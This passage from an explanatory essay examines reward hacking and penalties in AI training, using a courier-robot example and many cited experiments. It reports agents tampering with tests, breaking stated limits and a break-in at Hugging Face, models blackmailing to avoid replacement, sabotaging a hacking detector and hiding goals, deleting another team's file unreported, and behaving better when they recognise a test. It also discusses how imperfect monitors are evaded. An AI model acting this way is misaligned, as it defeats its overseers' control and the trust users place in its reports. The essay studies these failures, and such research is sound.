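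The 2.33 million bits amount to only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so designers with no other source of information would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. But reward models for language usually start from a language model, whose training text already contains a great deal about what people value, and that information also counts towards the theorem's requirement. How hard the requirement is to meet therefore depends on how small p is. Marklund and colleagues think of an outcome as everything the grid agent will ever observe. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

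### Do rewards generalise across outcomes?

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution. Under this assumption, people's dislike of crushed tulips would give a reward model no evidence about crushed roses. Real values have far more structure, and reward models do generalise some judgements to similar behaviour.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem that allows partial generalisation. It divides outcomes into known groups, called cells. Every outcome in a cell has the same true reward, so judging one outcome reveals the reward of them all, but rewards are independent between cells. The bound has the same form, except that p is now the attainability of the most attainable cell. If the agent can reach that cell in one environment out of a thousand, the example requires about 2,300 bits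 instead of 2.3 million.

They doubt that generalisation helps this much in practice, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. If a bridge is down, for example, the courier can't make any of the deliveries on the other side. When the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in each cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no more attainable than any one of its members, and the bound doesn't fall.

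This argument depends on how histories are grouped into cells. "The robot stayed in the depot and nothing changed" covers a huge number of detailed histories, and the robot can nearly always bring about one of them. If people value all those histories about equally, they form a cell with an attainability close to 1. The bound then falls to about 2.3 bits, too low to rule out anything. A proxy that recognised only this cell would produce a robot that did nothing, but designers could add other broad categories, such as deliveries that leave everyone's property intact. The difficult part is teaching a reward model to recognise such a category in situations absent from its training data.

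The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the proxy in advance. Marklund and colleagues recommend updating it as the agent works, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do for different reasons. Marklund and colleagues also note that developers usually stop training early and release a model whose parameters no longer change. Such a model isn't explicitly maximising a reward once it is in use. It might still behave as though it were, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

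Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reward hacking described in earlier research was benign, and that designers could usually fix it by changing the reward. The boat that circled in the lagoon is a typical case. Their theory is consistent with this record, because it predicts catastrophe only from extraordinarily capable agents. But the record would look the same if real rewards generalised well enough to prevent catastrophe at any level of capability, so it gives little reason to accept or reject the theory.

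### Optimising a poor proxy a little

Even a very poor proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. They start from P₀, a uniform choice among the best uninformed policies, and keep the agent close to it with a KL penalty. The agent then chooses a policy by the usual exponential formula for a KL penalty, with the optimisation pressure λ in place of 1/β. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches full optimisation. They prove that for any information limit K above zero, some proxy with at most K bits of information about the true reward, combined with some λ above zero, gives an expected true reward higher than V₀. The only condition is that the uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward.

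As λ rises from zero, the true return initially changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the proxy and true returns of the starting policies. Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number and adding random noise that is independent of the true reward. On average, the noise adds nothing to the covariance. The remaining covariance is positive, so a little optimisation increases the true return.

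An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows how the benefit can disappear. A model can give three answers, with acceptability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It starts by giving them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The reward model is partly fooled by a spurious feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest score. Training with a KL penalty of strength β gives the following results, where a lower β means stronger optimisation:

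| β | Share of the worst answer | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Full optimisation | 100% | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, because the good one scores much higher. The worst answer scores just 0.02 more than the good one, so it becomes the most likely answer only when optimisation is strong enough to amplify that small difference.

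Mild optimisation doesn't always help. If the courier starts by choosing the garden, the road and the depot equally often, the covariance between its proxy and true returns is −8, and even the slightest optimisation lowers the true return. If it starts by choosing the garden on only 1% of trips, the road on 49% and the depot on 50%, the covariance is about 15. The true return then rises from 3.8 to 6.9 at λ = 0.5, but falls to −1.5 at λ = 2.

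The harm from strong optimisation also depends on the proxy's largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers the effect of stricter selection by proxy score. When very large errors are common enough relative to very good results, a high score increasingly reflects error, and stricter selection stops improving results on the true goal. When such errors are more common still, stricter selection makes those results worse. The nonsense text that outscored GPT-5's answers shows that a reward model can make errors this large, although an ordinary training run might never encounter them.

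Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, but developers can't use it to work out how much optimisation is safe. They have one particular reward model and usually can't observe the true reward. They also can't tell from the proxy score when optimisation has gone too far. In the example with three answers, the average proxy score rises with every increase in optimisation, including those that make the answers worse.

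## What trained agents do when harm goes unpenalised

An agent may never discover a serious gap in its reward function during training. Experiments with language models give some idea of when agents do discover such gaps and how they behave afterwards.

### How training picks up a shortcut

Several of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models. The model attempts the same task several times. In its standard form, the algorithm then compares the reward r for each attempt with the rewards for the rest of the group:

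A = (r − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and attempts with a negative A less likely. Suppose the courier makes eight trips to the same customer. If it takes the road every time, all eight trips earn 8 and its policy doesn't change. If it cuts through the garden once and earns 10, that trip has an A of about 2.65 and each of the others has an A of about −0.38. The garden route therefore becomes more likely. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the garden trip's A would still be about 2.65 if it earned only 8.01.

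A tiny advantage is therefore enough for training to reinforce harmful behaviour, but the agent has to try the behaviour first. If it does so on one attempt in eight, about 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one example. If it does so on one attempt in a thousand, only 0.8% will.

### Rules that the reward leaves out

Shen trained agents with GRPO on tasks where they could succeed within the rules but could always earn more reward by breaking them. In one kind of task, the agent completes computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send, but nothing enforces the limit, and extra requests get more jobs done. The reward measures completed work accurately but does not penalise exceeding the limit.

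The model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, and it already broke the rules fairly often before training. Shen counted a violation as profitable only if it earned more than any rule-following run could. On one set of request tasks, 12.5% of the untrained model's attempts met this standard, which is the one-in-eight rate used in the courier example.

Shen then varied the share of training tasks that contained the conflict. In the rest, the agent had permission to use the extra requests. Early in training, a model with the conflict in a quarter of its tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts on new request tasks, compared with 81.3% for a model trained equally long on conflict tasks alone. The lower share only delayed the problem. After 128 updates, the first model committed profitable violations in 47 of 48 attempts (97.9%). By then it had trained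 on 256 tasks, attempting each eight times.

Training also introduced violations on nine request tasks. The untrained model kept to its allowance in all 36 attempts, but after training on the task reward, it broke the rules in 32 of 36.

The trained model also did more real work, including on tasks where it had permission for everything it did. A developer who tracked only the amount and quality of the work would have seen steady progress. In another kind of task, the reward was easier to earn without doing the work. The agent had to repair software and publish a report showing that the repaired version passed its tests, but it could publish an old passing report instead. After training on that task alone, it broke the rules in all 48 attempts, up from one, and did much less repair work.

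### The same training with a penalty

In the other arm of the experiment, Shen subtracted 1 from the reward for any run whose record contained a violation. This is a large penalty compared with some of the advantages that violations offered. In one task, the best possible rule-following run earned 0.87 and a known violation earned 0.91. The results for request tasks were as follows, with work measured on a scale from 0 to 1:

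| | Untrained | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Profitable violations | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tasks finished within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done with a limited allowance | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a full allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

When it was allowed a limited number of requests, the penalised model did less work than the unpenalised one, which got much of its output from requests it had no permission to send. With a full allowance, the penalised model used the extra requests and did nearly as much work as the unpenalised one. It had learned to follow the permission it was given, which is more useful than a general reluctance to send requests.

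Some of the penalty's effect carried over to rules that the model had not trained on. On 32 unseen tasks, the agent had to publish work with up-to-date evidence that it was correct, and the owner changed the requirements partway through. The penalised model finished within the rules in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the model trained on the task reward alone. The untrained model managed 67.2%, so training without a penalty had made it worse at following the rules. All three did the work itself perfectly. When Shen combined the changing requirements with changing permissions, the penalised model's success rate fell to 56.3% and the unpenalised model's fell to 45.3%.

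The timing of the penalty also mattered. When Shen added it only after the model had learned the shortcut, the model still broke the rules in 34 of 48 attempts on request tasks, compared with 44 of 48 when training continued on the task reward alone.

These results come from one small model, trained once per arm in each comparison, so they don't show how much the outcome varies between training runs. The penalty also depended on a program that read the whole record of a run and recognised every violation. Shen could write that program because Shen had written the rules.

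### Models that don't find the loophole

Other models often don't cheat even when cheating would earn them reward. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a number puzzle in which the model has to combine a list of numbers to reach a target. The model can edit two files, one for its answer and one containing the test that checks it, and it earns the main reward if the test passes. It can therefore earn that reward by solving the puzzle, swapping it for an easier one, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers could measure cheating exactly because a separate check, hidden from the model, compared each answer with the original puzzle.

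Of eight models trained on this reward with GRPO, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzles, even though rewriting the test would have earned them just as much reward for less effort.

Khalifa and colleagues then repeated the training on models that had resisted cheating, but first taught them to imitate solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Developers often prepare a model for reinforcement learning this way. When o4-mini couldn't solve a puzzle, it occasionally cheated. The researchers used the usual filter, keeping solutions that passed the test, so the cheating solutions stayed in. These made up about 1.2% of the final 15,599 examples, or fewer than 200.

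After the imitation stage, the models hardly ever cheated. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several had begun to, and two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, eventually cheated in more than 96% of cases. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size, still almost never did. The overall pattern fits the arithmetic of groups of eight, since a few examples can make cheating common enough to appear during training, and reinforcement learning then amplifies it. The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target number to one it could reach.

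In smaller models, the share of cheating examples mattered. Khalifa and colleagues replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of 2,000 examples with cheating ones. With 5%, cheating began later and, in two of the three models, levelled off at a lower rate.

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, also had trouble producing the behaviour they wanted to study. *Investigating reward hacking* describes their set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning led to less cheating than they expected, perhaps because the Qwen 3 models they used tended not to carry a habit of cheating from one problem to the next. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carried the habit over much more readily when trained on examples.

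In terms of the four-premise argument, harmful behaviour went unpenalised and increased reward in all these experiments. They differed in whether training led the model to this behaviour, which depended heavily on the model's existing tendencies.

### Cheating in production training

Small test environments may not resemble the training that companies use for their products. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which used real coding tasks from the training of the company's Claude models. They chose tasks that they knew a model could cheat on. One trick was to end the test program before any test had run, using the exit code that signals success. They told the model about such tricks, either in documents added to its earlier training or in its instructions.

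The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that had never earned it any reward. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

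Changing the wording of the training instructions prevented most of this. With instructions that allowed cheating, the model cheated in more than 99% of cases but misbehaved 75–90% less in other respects. Cheating went unpenalised in both versions. The researchers think cheating teaches a model to act like something untrustworthy only when it goes against the model's instructions.

A reward that overlooks only a minor form of cheating could still produce an agent that does something much worse, so a list of the harms it fails to penalise may be incomplete as a guide to what the agent will do. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports a similar effect. Models that had learned to cheat in nearly harmless ways also became more likely to cheat when it required serious harm and avoiding oversight, although their awareness of being tested may have contributed.

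It is less clear how often real training goes this way, because Anthropic's researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and chose the vulnerable tasks. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* describes a training run in which successful cheating stayed very rare. The researchers ran some of the same tests on that model and found no sign of misaligned goals.

### The Hugging Face incident

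In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some of the tasks were impossible as set. Many agents kept trying instead of reporting this, and overrode a restriction they knew about. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

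One possible cause is what Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) call "goal pressure" in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*. Training creates this pressure if it rewards a finished task but not an honest report that the task is impossible. An agent trained this way can only earn reward on an impossible task by cheating. The courier would be under this kind of pressure if its designers sent it out while the road was closed and gave it no reward for coming back to say so. Baum and colleagues also argue that an agent will accept a penalty if the gain is large enough.

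The agents knew about the restriction and violated it anyway, which is not unusual. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat while referring to them in their written reasoning.

The incident shows one way this behaviour can arise, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents behave like this in general. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack aren't 700 separate cases, because they were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how strongly such contact can influence agents, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that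 work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate had cheated and had the work accepted, 94% cheated.

Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat. Agents also kept cheating once the shared record was gone. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record. The agents received no further training during any of this, so a harmful behaviour that one agent never discovered in training could still spread to it from another.

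A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that the July behaviour was not specific to one model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes fully simulated cybersecurity tests in which nobody asked the model to attack anything outside the test. GPT-6 Astra, released after the incident, made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. To measure what the model would attempt, the institute had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

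### Reward as a shaping force

Much of the theory about unpenalised harm describes agents that pursue reward as effectively as possible. Alex Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) argues that trained agents are usually not like this. In policy gradient methods, which include GRPO, reward determines how large a change training makes and in which direction:

change in parameters ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

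The gradient term is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, and A multiplies it. The reward enters only through A. It strengthens whatever calculations led to the action, whether or not they had anything to do with reward. Turner's example is an agent that earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens calculations such as "there is rubbish nearby, so pick it up". The agent may come to want rubbish in bins, or it may simply pick up rubbish by habit. It will come to want reward only if thinking about reward helped it act well.

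If Turner is right, we cannot predict an agent's behaviour by working out what would maximise its reward. An agent that cares about putting away rubbish has no reason to seize control of the reward signal, even though doing so would maximise its reward. It might even avoid doing so, because the extra reward would change what it cares about.

The six models that never learned to cheat at number puzzles support this view, since cheating was the optimal policy and easy to describe. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before reinforcement learning, so they start it with many of the habits that writing reflects, including doing a task in the expected way. Likewise, a courier that had learned to drive by imitating careful drivers would hardly ever drive through a garden, so training would have little chance to reinforce doing so.

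But Turner's argument is less reassuring about harms that an agent does try. Shen's model sometimes sent more requests than it was allowed, and training made this more common. This didn't require the model to have reward as a goal. *Why do models task game* offers some evidence that much cheating works like this. Across many models, those that cheated more as agents also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a nonexistent software tool. This could reflect a general habit of bluffing rather than a plan to deceive, though the correlation might have another cause.

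Some agents may also learn to care about their scores. According to MIRI, agents sometimes reason explicitly about fooling the program that grades them. Shen cites *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that models can learn to seek reward. Turner argues that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's main goal, which is compatible with some training runs producing agents that seek it.

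### Goal misgeneralisation

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent behaves well in training and keeps its skills in new situations, but uses them to pursue something its designers didn't intend.

The standard example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned reward for getting the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the right-hand end of the level, skilfully avoiding the obstacles.

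*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. The agent trained alongside an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that partner too, which lost it reward.

Changing the reward function without changing the training situations could not have prevented this. Two policies that choose the same actions, with the same probabilities, in every state included in training have the same expected return in training under any reward function. Which of them the agent learns therefore depends on other things, such as the structure of its network and its earlier training.

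Suppose the courier's reward now subtracts the full 20 for damage to gardens, and every garden in the town where it trains has a fence. Avoiding gardens and avoiding fences lead to identical trips, so both earn the highest possible return. If the courier has learned to avoid fences and is then sent to a town with open gardens, it will drive through them. The reward function would correctly penalise this, but it no longer changes the courier's behaviour once training is over.

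A trained agent may avoid a harm even if its reward function doesn't penalise it. For example, a robot whose reward ignored gardens would still leave the flowers alone if it had learned in training to stay on hard surfaces. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the reward has no gaps.

### How often current models cheat

The most recent measurements suggest that some developers have greatly reduced cheating by their models. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test measures how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines figures from Gray Swan with others from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI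 та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
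| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The test covers more than fooling a scoring program. Faisal describes a scenario, a modern version of the robot and the vase, in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

The improvement is recent. In July 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five leading models tested by the AI Security Institute cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Progress has also been uneven across models, as The Decoder's headline *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* indicates. An older generation also did well on some tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gave 13 models opportunities to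 skip checks or tamper with tests, reward hacking rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model.

Cheating rates from different tests are hard to compare, because each depends on how tempting the shortcuts are and how easily a model can recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found average rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on another benchmark, although the two models tied in Gray Swan's test. peralice also took a task on which Fable 5.2 cheated and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%).

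peralice calls these results tentative. If they hold up, a low score for Fable 5.2 may partly reflect its ability to tell when somebody is measuring its behaviour. And even an accurate score wouldn't reveal why a model behaves well. Its developers might have repaired their rewards, removed tasks that invited cheating, or trained good habits that the rewards on individual tasks didn't erode.

### Clearer instructions

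In some cases the agent may not have understood that it was doing anything wrong. One widely discussed test asked GPT-6 Astra to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The instructions said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The model could access Stockfish from its own workspace and use it to choose moves. Hoang (2026) repeated the test in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, and the model used Stockfish in all 20 games. It won 19, drew one, and never disclosed that it had used Stockfish.

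Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might count them as part of its ability. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what you can work out by your own thinking, the model stopped using the chess program in all five games tested. Hoang then looked for the shortest change that would work. Asking the model to use its "own reasoning" instead of its "ability" reduced use of the program to one game in ten, and the model lost the other nine. A linked note that said only "Own reasoning." reduced use to zero in ten.

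These samples are small, and zero cases in ten games is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to be chance, and the rate also fell in another small test. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* reports that the model used the chess program in three games out of ten with ordinary instructions, and in none out of ten after a 95-word appeal to honesty and integrity that didn't mention chess programs.

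Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, objected that this doesn't make such a model safe to use. Hoang could try 41 versions of the instructions and see which ones worked, but a user with a real task needs to know in advance that the model will do what they mean, including what they didn't think to specify. The courier's designers had the same problem with the garden.

Clear instructions also aren't always enough. Shen stated the rules in every task, and the model still learned to break them when doing so earned more reward. Larger models respond only partly to direct warnings. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that had no solution. The model cheated on 37.5% of them with no warning and on 20% when the instructions told it not to. With the warning, the rate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell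 from 45% to 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer, the warning seems to have made Opus 4.6 cheat more often, raising its rate from 24% to 31.6%.

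## Whether adding penalties is enough

The penalty in Shen's experiments relied on a program that caught every violation, but most harms are harder to spot. A penalty that applies only to detected harms has to be larger, and under some conditions no penalty is large enough.

### Imperfect detection

Suppose a monitor notices a harmful act with probability d and then subtracts a penalty λ. The act costs the agent λd on average, so harmless behaviour earns more only if

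λ · d > Vs − Vc

For the courier, the right-hand side is 2. If the monitor detects 30% of garden crossings, a penalty of 5 lowers the average reward for the garden route from 10 to 8.5. The road gives 8, so the robot still crosses the garden. If the monitor detects half the crossings, the same penalty lowers the garden reward to 7.5 and the robot takes the road. With 30% detection, the penalty has to exceed about 6.7, or about 33.3 when roadworks make the depot the only harmless option.

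In 1968, the economist Gary Becker gave the same condition for deterring crime, and *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) applies it to AI agents. Courts can't fine people more than they own, but a developer can set a penalty as high as it likes, so even rare checks might be enough. Gans and Holden find that this works if evidence of the violation survives any attempt to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs the developer will check.

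The training algorithm can also limit the effect of a large penalty. Because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within each group, a single garden crossing among eight trips gets an advantage, A, of about −2.65 if the monitor detects it, whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000. If the monitor misses it, A is about 2.65. With 30% detection, groups like this reinforce crossing on average, however large the penalty. A larger penalty has more effect in groups with several crossings, but only up to a limit.

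*TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, reports the same problem in practice. Its agents could check for danger before acting. When the researchers multiplied the penalties by 4 or 8, the agents still rarely checked, and most episodes that contained a danger still ended in a violation.

### Rules as prices

Baum and colleagues argue that penalties have a more basic limit. Their argument about what training favours has five premises:

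1. Training shapes an agent only through the reward it gives to behaviour that it scores.
2. A reward can express a rule only as a price. It can make crossing a garden cost 20, but it can't remove crossing from the options that the agent weighs. An agent that treats the rule as a price will break it whenever the gain is larger.
3. Training charges the price only when it registers a violation.
4. Training also rewards finishing the task, and in some scored runs only an unnoticed violation will finish it.
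5. After release, agents mostly act where nothing scores them. They can often tell whether anyone would notice a violation, and they may stand to gain more from one than they ever did in training.

Baum and colleagues explain the second premise with the example of an agent that negotiates by email and handles confidential messages. A person who respects confidentiality doesn't treat closing the deal as a reason to disclose a message. A reward function with a penalty for disclosure scores the deal and the disclosure on the same scale, so a valuable enough deal outweighs the penalty.

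The third and fourth premises concern which agents training favours. Suppose the penalty for crossing a garden is 20, but the monitor covers only some streets. One courier never crosses gardens, and another crosses them only on streets without a monitor. Training gives them the following rewards:

| Training trip | Never crosses | Crosses only where unmonitored |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored street | 8 | 8 |
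| Unmonitored street, road open | 8 | 10 |
| Unmonitored street, road closed | 0 | 10 |

Raising the penalty changes none of these numbers, because neither courier ever incurs it. The difference is largest when the road is closed, which is the situation Baum and colleagues mean by goal pressure. They conclude that training makes the second kind of agent more likely than the first, and that the two differ mainly where developers have no records. The goal of finishing the task is enough for their argument, so they don't assume that the agent has developed secret goals of its own. They also don't conclude that every trained agent complies only conditionally.

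A 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues has been cited as evidence that agents break rules when the gain outweighs the penalty. The experiment placed 16 models in simulated companies. Two of them, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used blackmail in 96% of runs when it was the only way to reach their goals or avoid replacement. The models' reasoning included statements that this was wrong. When Claude Opus 4 was told to assess first whether the scenario was a test, it used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as tests.

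These figures show that a model's compliance can depend on the stakes and on whether it classifies the situation as real. They are weaker evidence that penalties caused this dependence. Anthropic traced the behaviour mainly to text from the model's early training that portrayed AI as self-preserving, and its later models reportedly score zero on the same test.

### Replies to the argument

The second premise combines a claim about rewards with a claim about agents. The claim about rewards is sound for any reward that adds everything up into a single number. The claim that a trained agent decides by weighing gains against losses is an empirical matter. If Turner is right that reward mainly strengthens habits, a courier might learn never to consider gardens. Baum and colleagues accept that a network might come to contain something like a firm constraint, but they argue that nothing in the training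 objective selects for one. They also accept that their account of penalties doesn't cover supervised training on examples or on documents that explain the rules, because such training attaches no penalty to violations. Anthropic's later models had received training of this kind.

Experiments with instructions suggest that models don't always weigh a rule against the reward for breaking it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), seven models worked on coding tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of them cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. The researchers then told the models in one sentence which had priority. None of the models cheated in 280 further episodes, and they reported the conflict in 279. The tasks and tests were unchanged, so much of the earlier cheating probably came from confusion over which instruction to follow.

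*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found the opposite effect in language models acting as purchasing agents for a company. Stating the penalty for breaking an environmental rule could lead the models to treat a legal obligation as a calculation that favoured breaking it. This would be harder to explain if the models had already been treating the rule purely as a price.

Rules learned where a monitor notices violations may carry over to places where it doesn't. Shen's penalised model did better than the unpenalised one on rules it had never trained on, but the program checked those runs too, so we don't know what the model would do unobserved. Whether a rule carries over depends partly on whether anything distinguishes monitored places from unmonitored ones. If the courier's monitor misses crossings at random, the robot can't learn to cross only when nobody will notice, so a penalty that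 is large enough on average deters it even on trips that the monitor misses. Baum and colleagues agree that random checks make detection harder for agents to predict, but reply that a large enough gain would still outweigh the penalty.

They also argue that no test can settle the matter, because an agent that behaves well when it seems to be unobserved may have recognised the test. This is a good reason not to treat such tests as proof, but their further claim that behaviour under observation yields no estimate at all of how the agent behaves unobserved seems too strong. They count a violation in a disguised test as evidence that an agent complies only conditionally. By the rules of probability, good behaviour in the same test must be some evidence against this, though it may be very weak if the agent is good at recognising tests.

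Another reply is that training may favour simple policies, and "never cross a garden" is simpler than "never cross a garden where there is a monitor". Baum and colleagues answer that training also favours reusing abilities a model already has, and language models can often already tell when someone is testing them. In any case, such biases matter mostly when policies earn about the same reward, and under goal pressure the conditional policy earns more.

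How strongly training favours conditional compliance depends on how often it includes tasks that the agent can finish only through an unnoticed violation, and on whether the agent ever tries one. The argument leaves both open. Baum and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that OpenAI's o3 model, over one training run, increasingly put the grader's judgement ahead of what developers or users intended. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. Prioritising a grader's judgement is not quite the same as complying conditionally, but the failed replication suggests that training pressures don't have the same result in every model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training, which could help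 replace arguments about the size of the effect with data.

Some developers have also greatly improved their models' behaviour. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions for 60 episodes each on coding tasks with a faulty test. Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) cheated in 80% of episodes, while Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%. Three Claude models from September and October never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in at least 91.7% of episodes. These figures don't show what changed in training, so penalties may explain little of the improvement. Baum and colleagues would presume, until someone rules it out, that such gains come partly from models getting better at recognising tests. But a model can avoid a penalty for cheating without reporting the faulty test, so models that report it are doing more than the penalty requires.

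### Safe RLHF

A fixed penalty fails if the gain from violating turns out to be larger than the designers expected. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, adjusts the penalty during training instead. It learns two functions from separate human judgements: a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. It then looks for the policy that

maximises J_reward(π), subject to J_cost(π) ≤ b

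where J_cost is the expected cost and b is a limit that the designers choose. To enforce the limit, training raises J_reward − λ · J_cost and keeps changing λ, which is known as a Lagrange multiplier. It increases λ while the measured cost is above the limit and reduces λ while the cost is below it.

Suppose each garden crossing counts as one violation and the designers allow crossings on at most 5% of trips. If the courier crosses with probability p, training tries to maximise 8 + 2p − λp, where λ is the penalty per crossing. While λ is below 2, crossing raises this total, so the courier crosses more often and λ rises. Once λ passes 2, crossings become less frequent, and when they fall below 5% of trips, λ starts to fall. λ therefore hovers around 2, the break-even penalty, without anyone having to work out what a crossing gains.

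Random misses don't stop this mechanism from reaching the right penalty. If the monitor detects only 30% of crossings, λ settles near 6.7. The limit becomes less accurate, though, because a measured rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 17%. Predictable misses are a more serious problem. Crossings on unmonitored streets add nothing to the measured rate, so no value of λ deters them, and training may reduce λ because the constraint appears to hold.

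Safe RLHF therefore meets part of the argument, because it can stop gains from outweighing the penalty in situations that occur often enough in training. But the adjustment ends with training, so an urgent delivery worth 30 could still outweigh whatever penalty the courier has learned. The limit also applies to an average, so it allows some violations. For this reason, Baum and colleagues count the method as another way of setting a penalty. They note that a strict order of priority, in which no amount of task reward could make up for a violation, would remove the problem of large gains. In practice, though, such methods enforce the priority only within a tolerance, and they still measure only the violations that someone notices.

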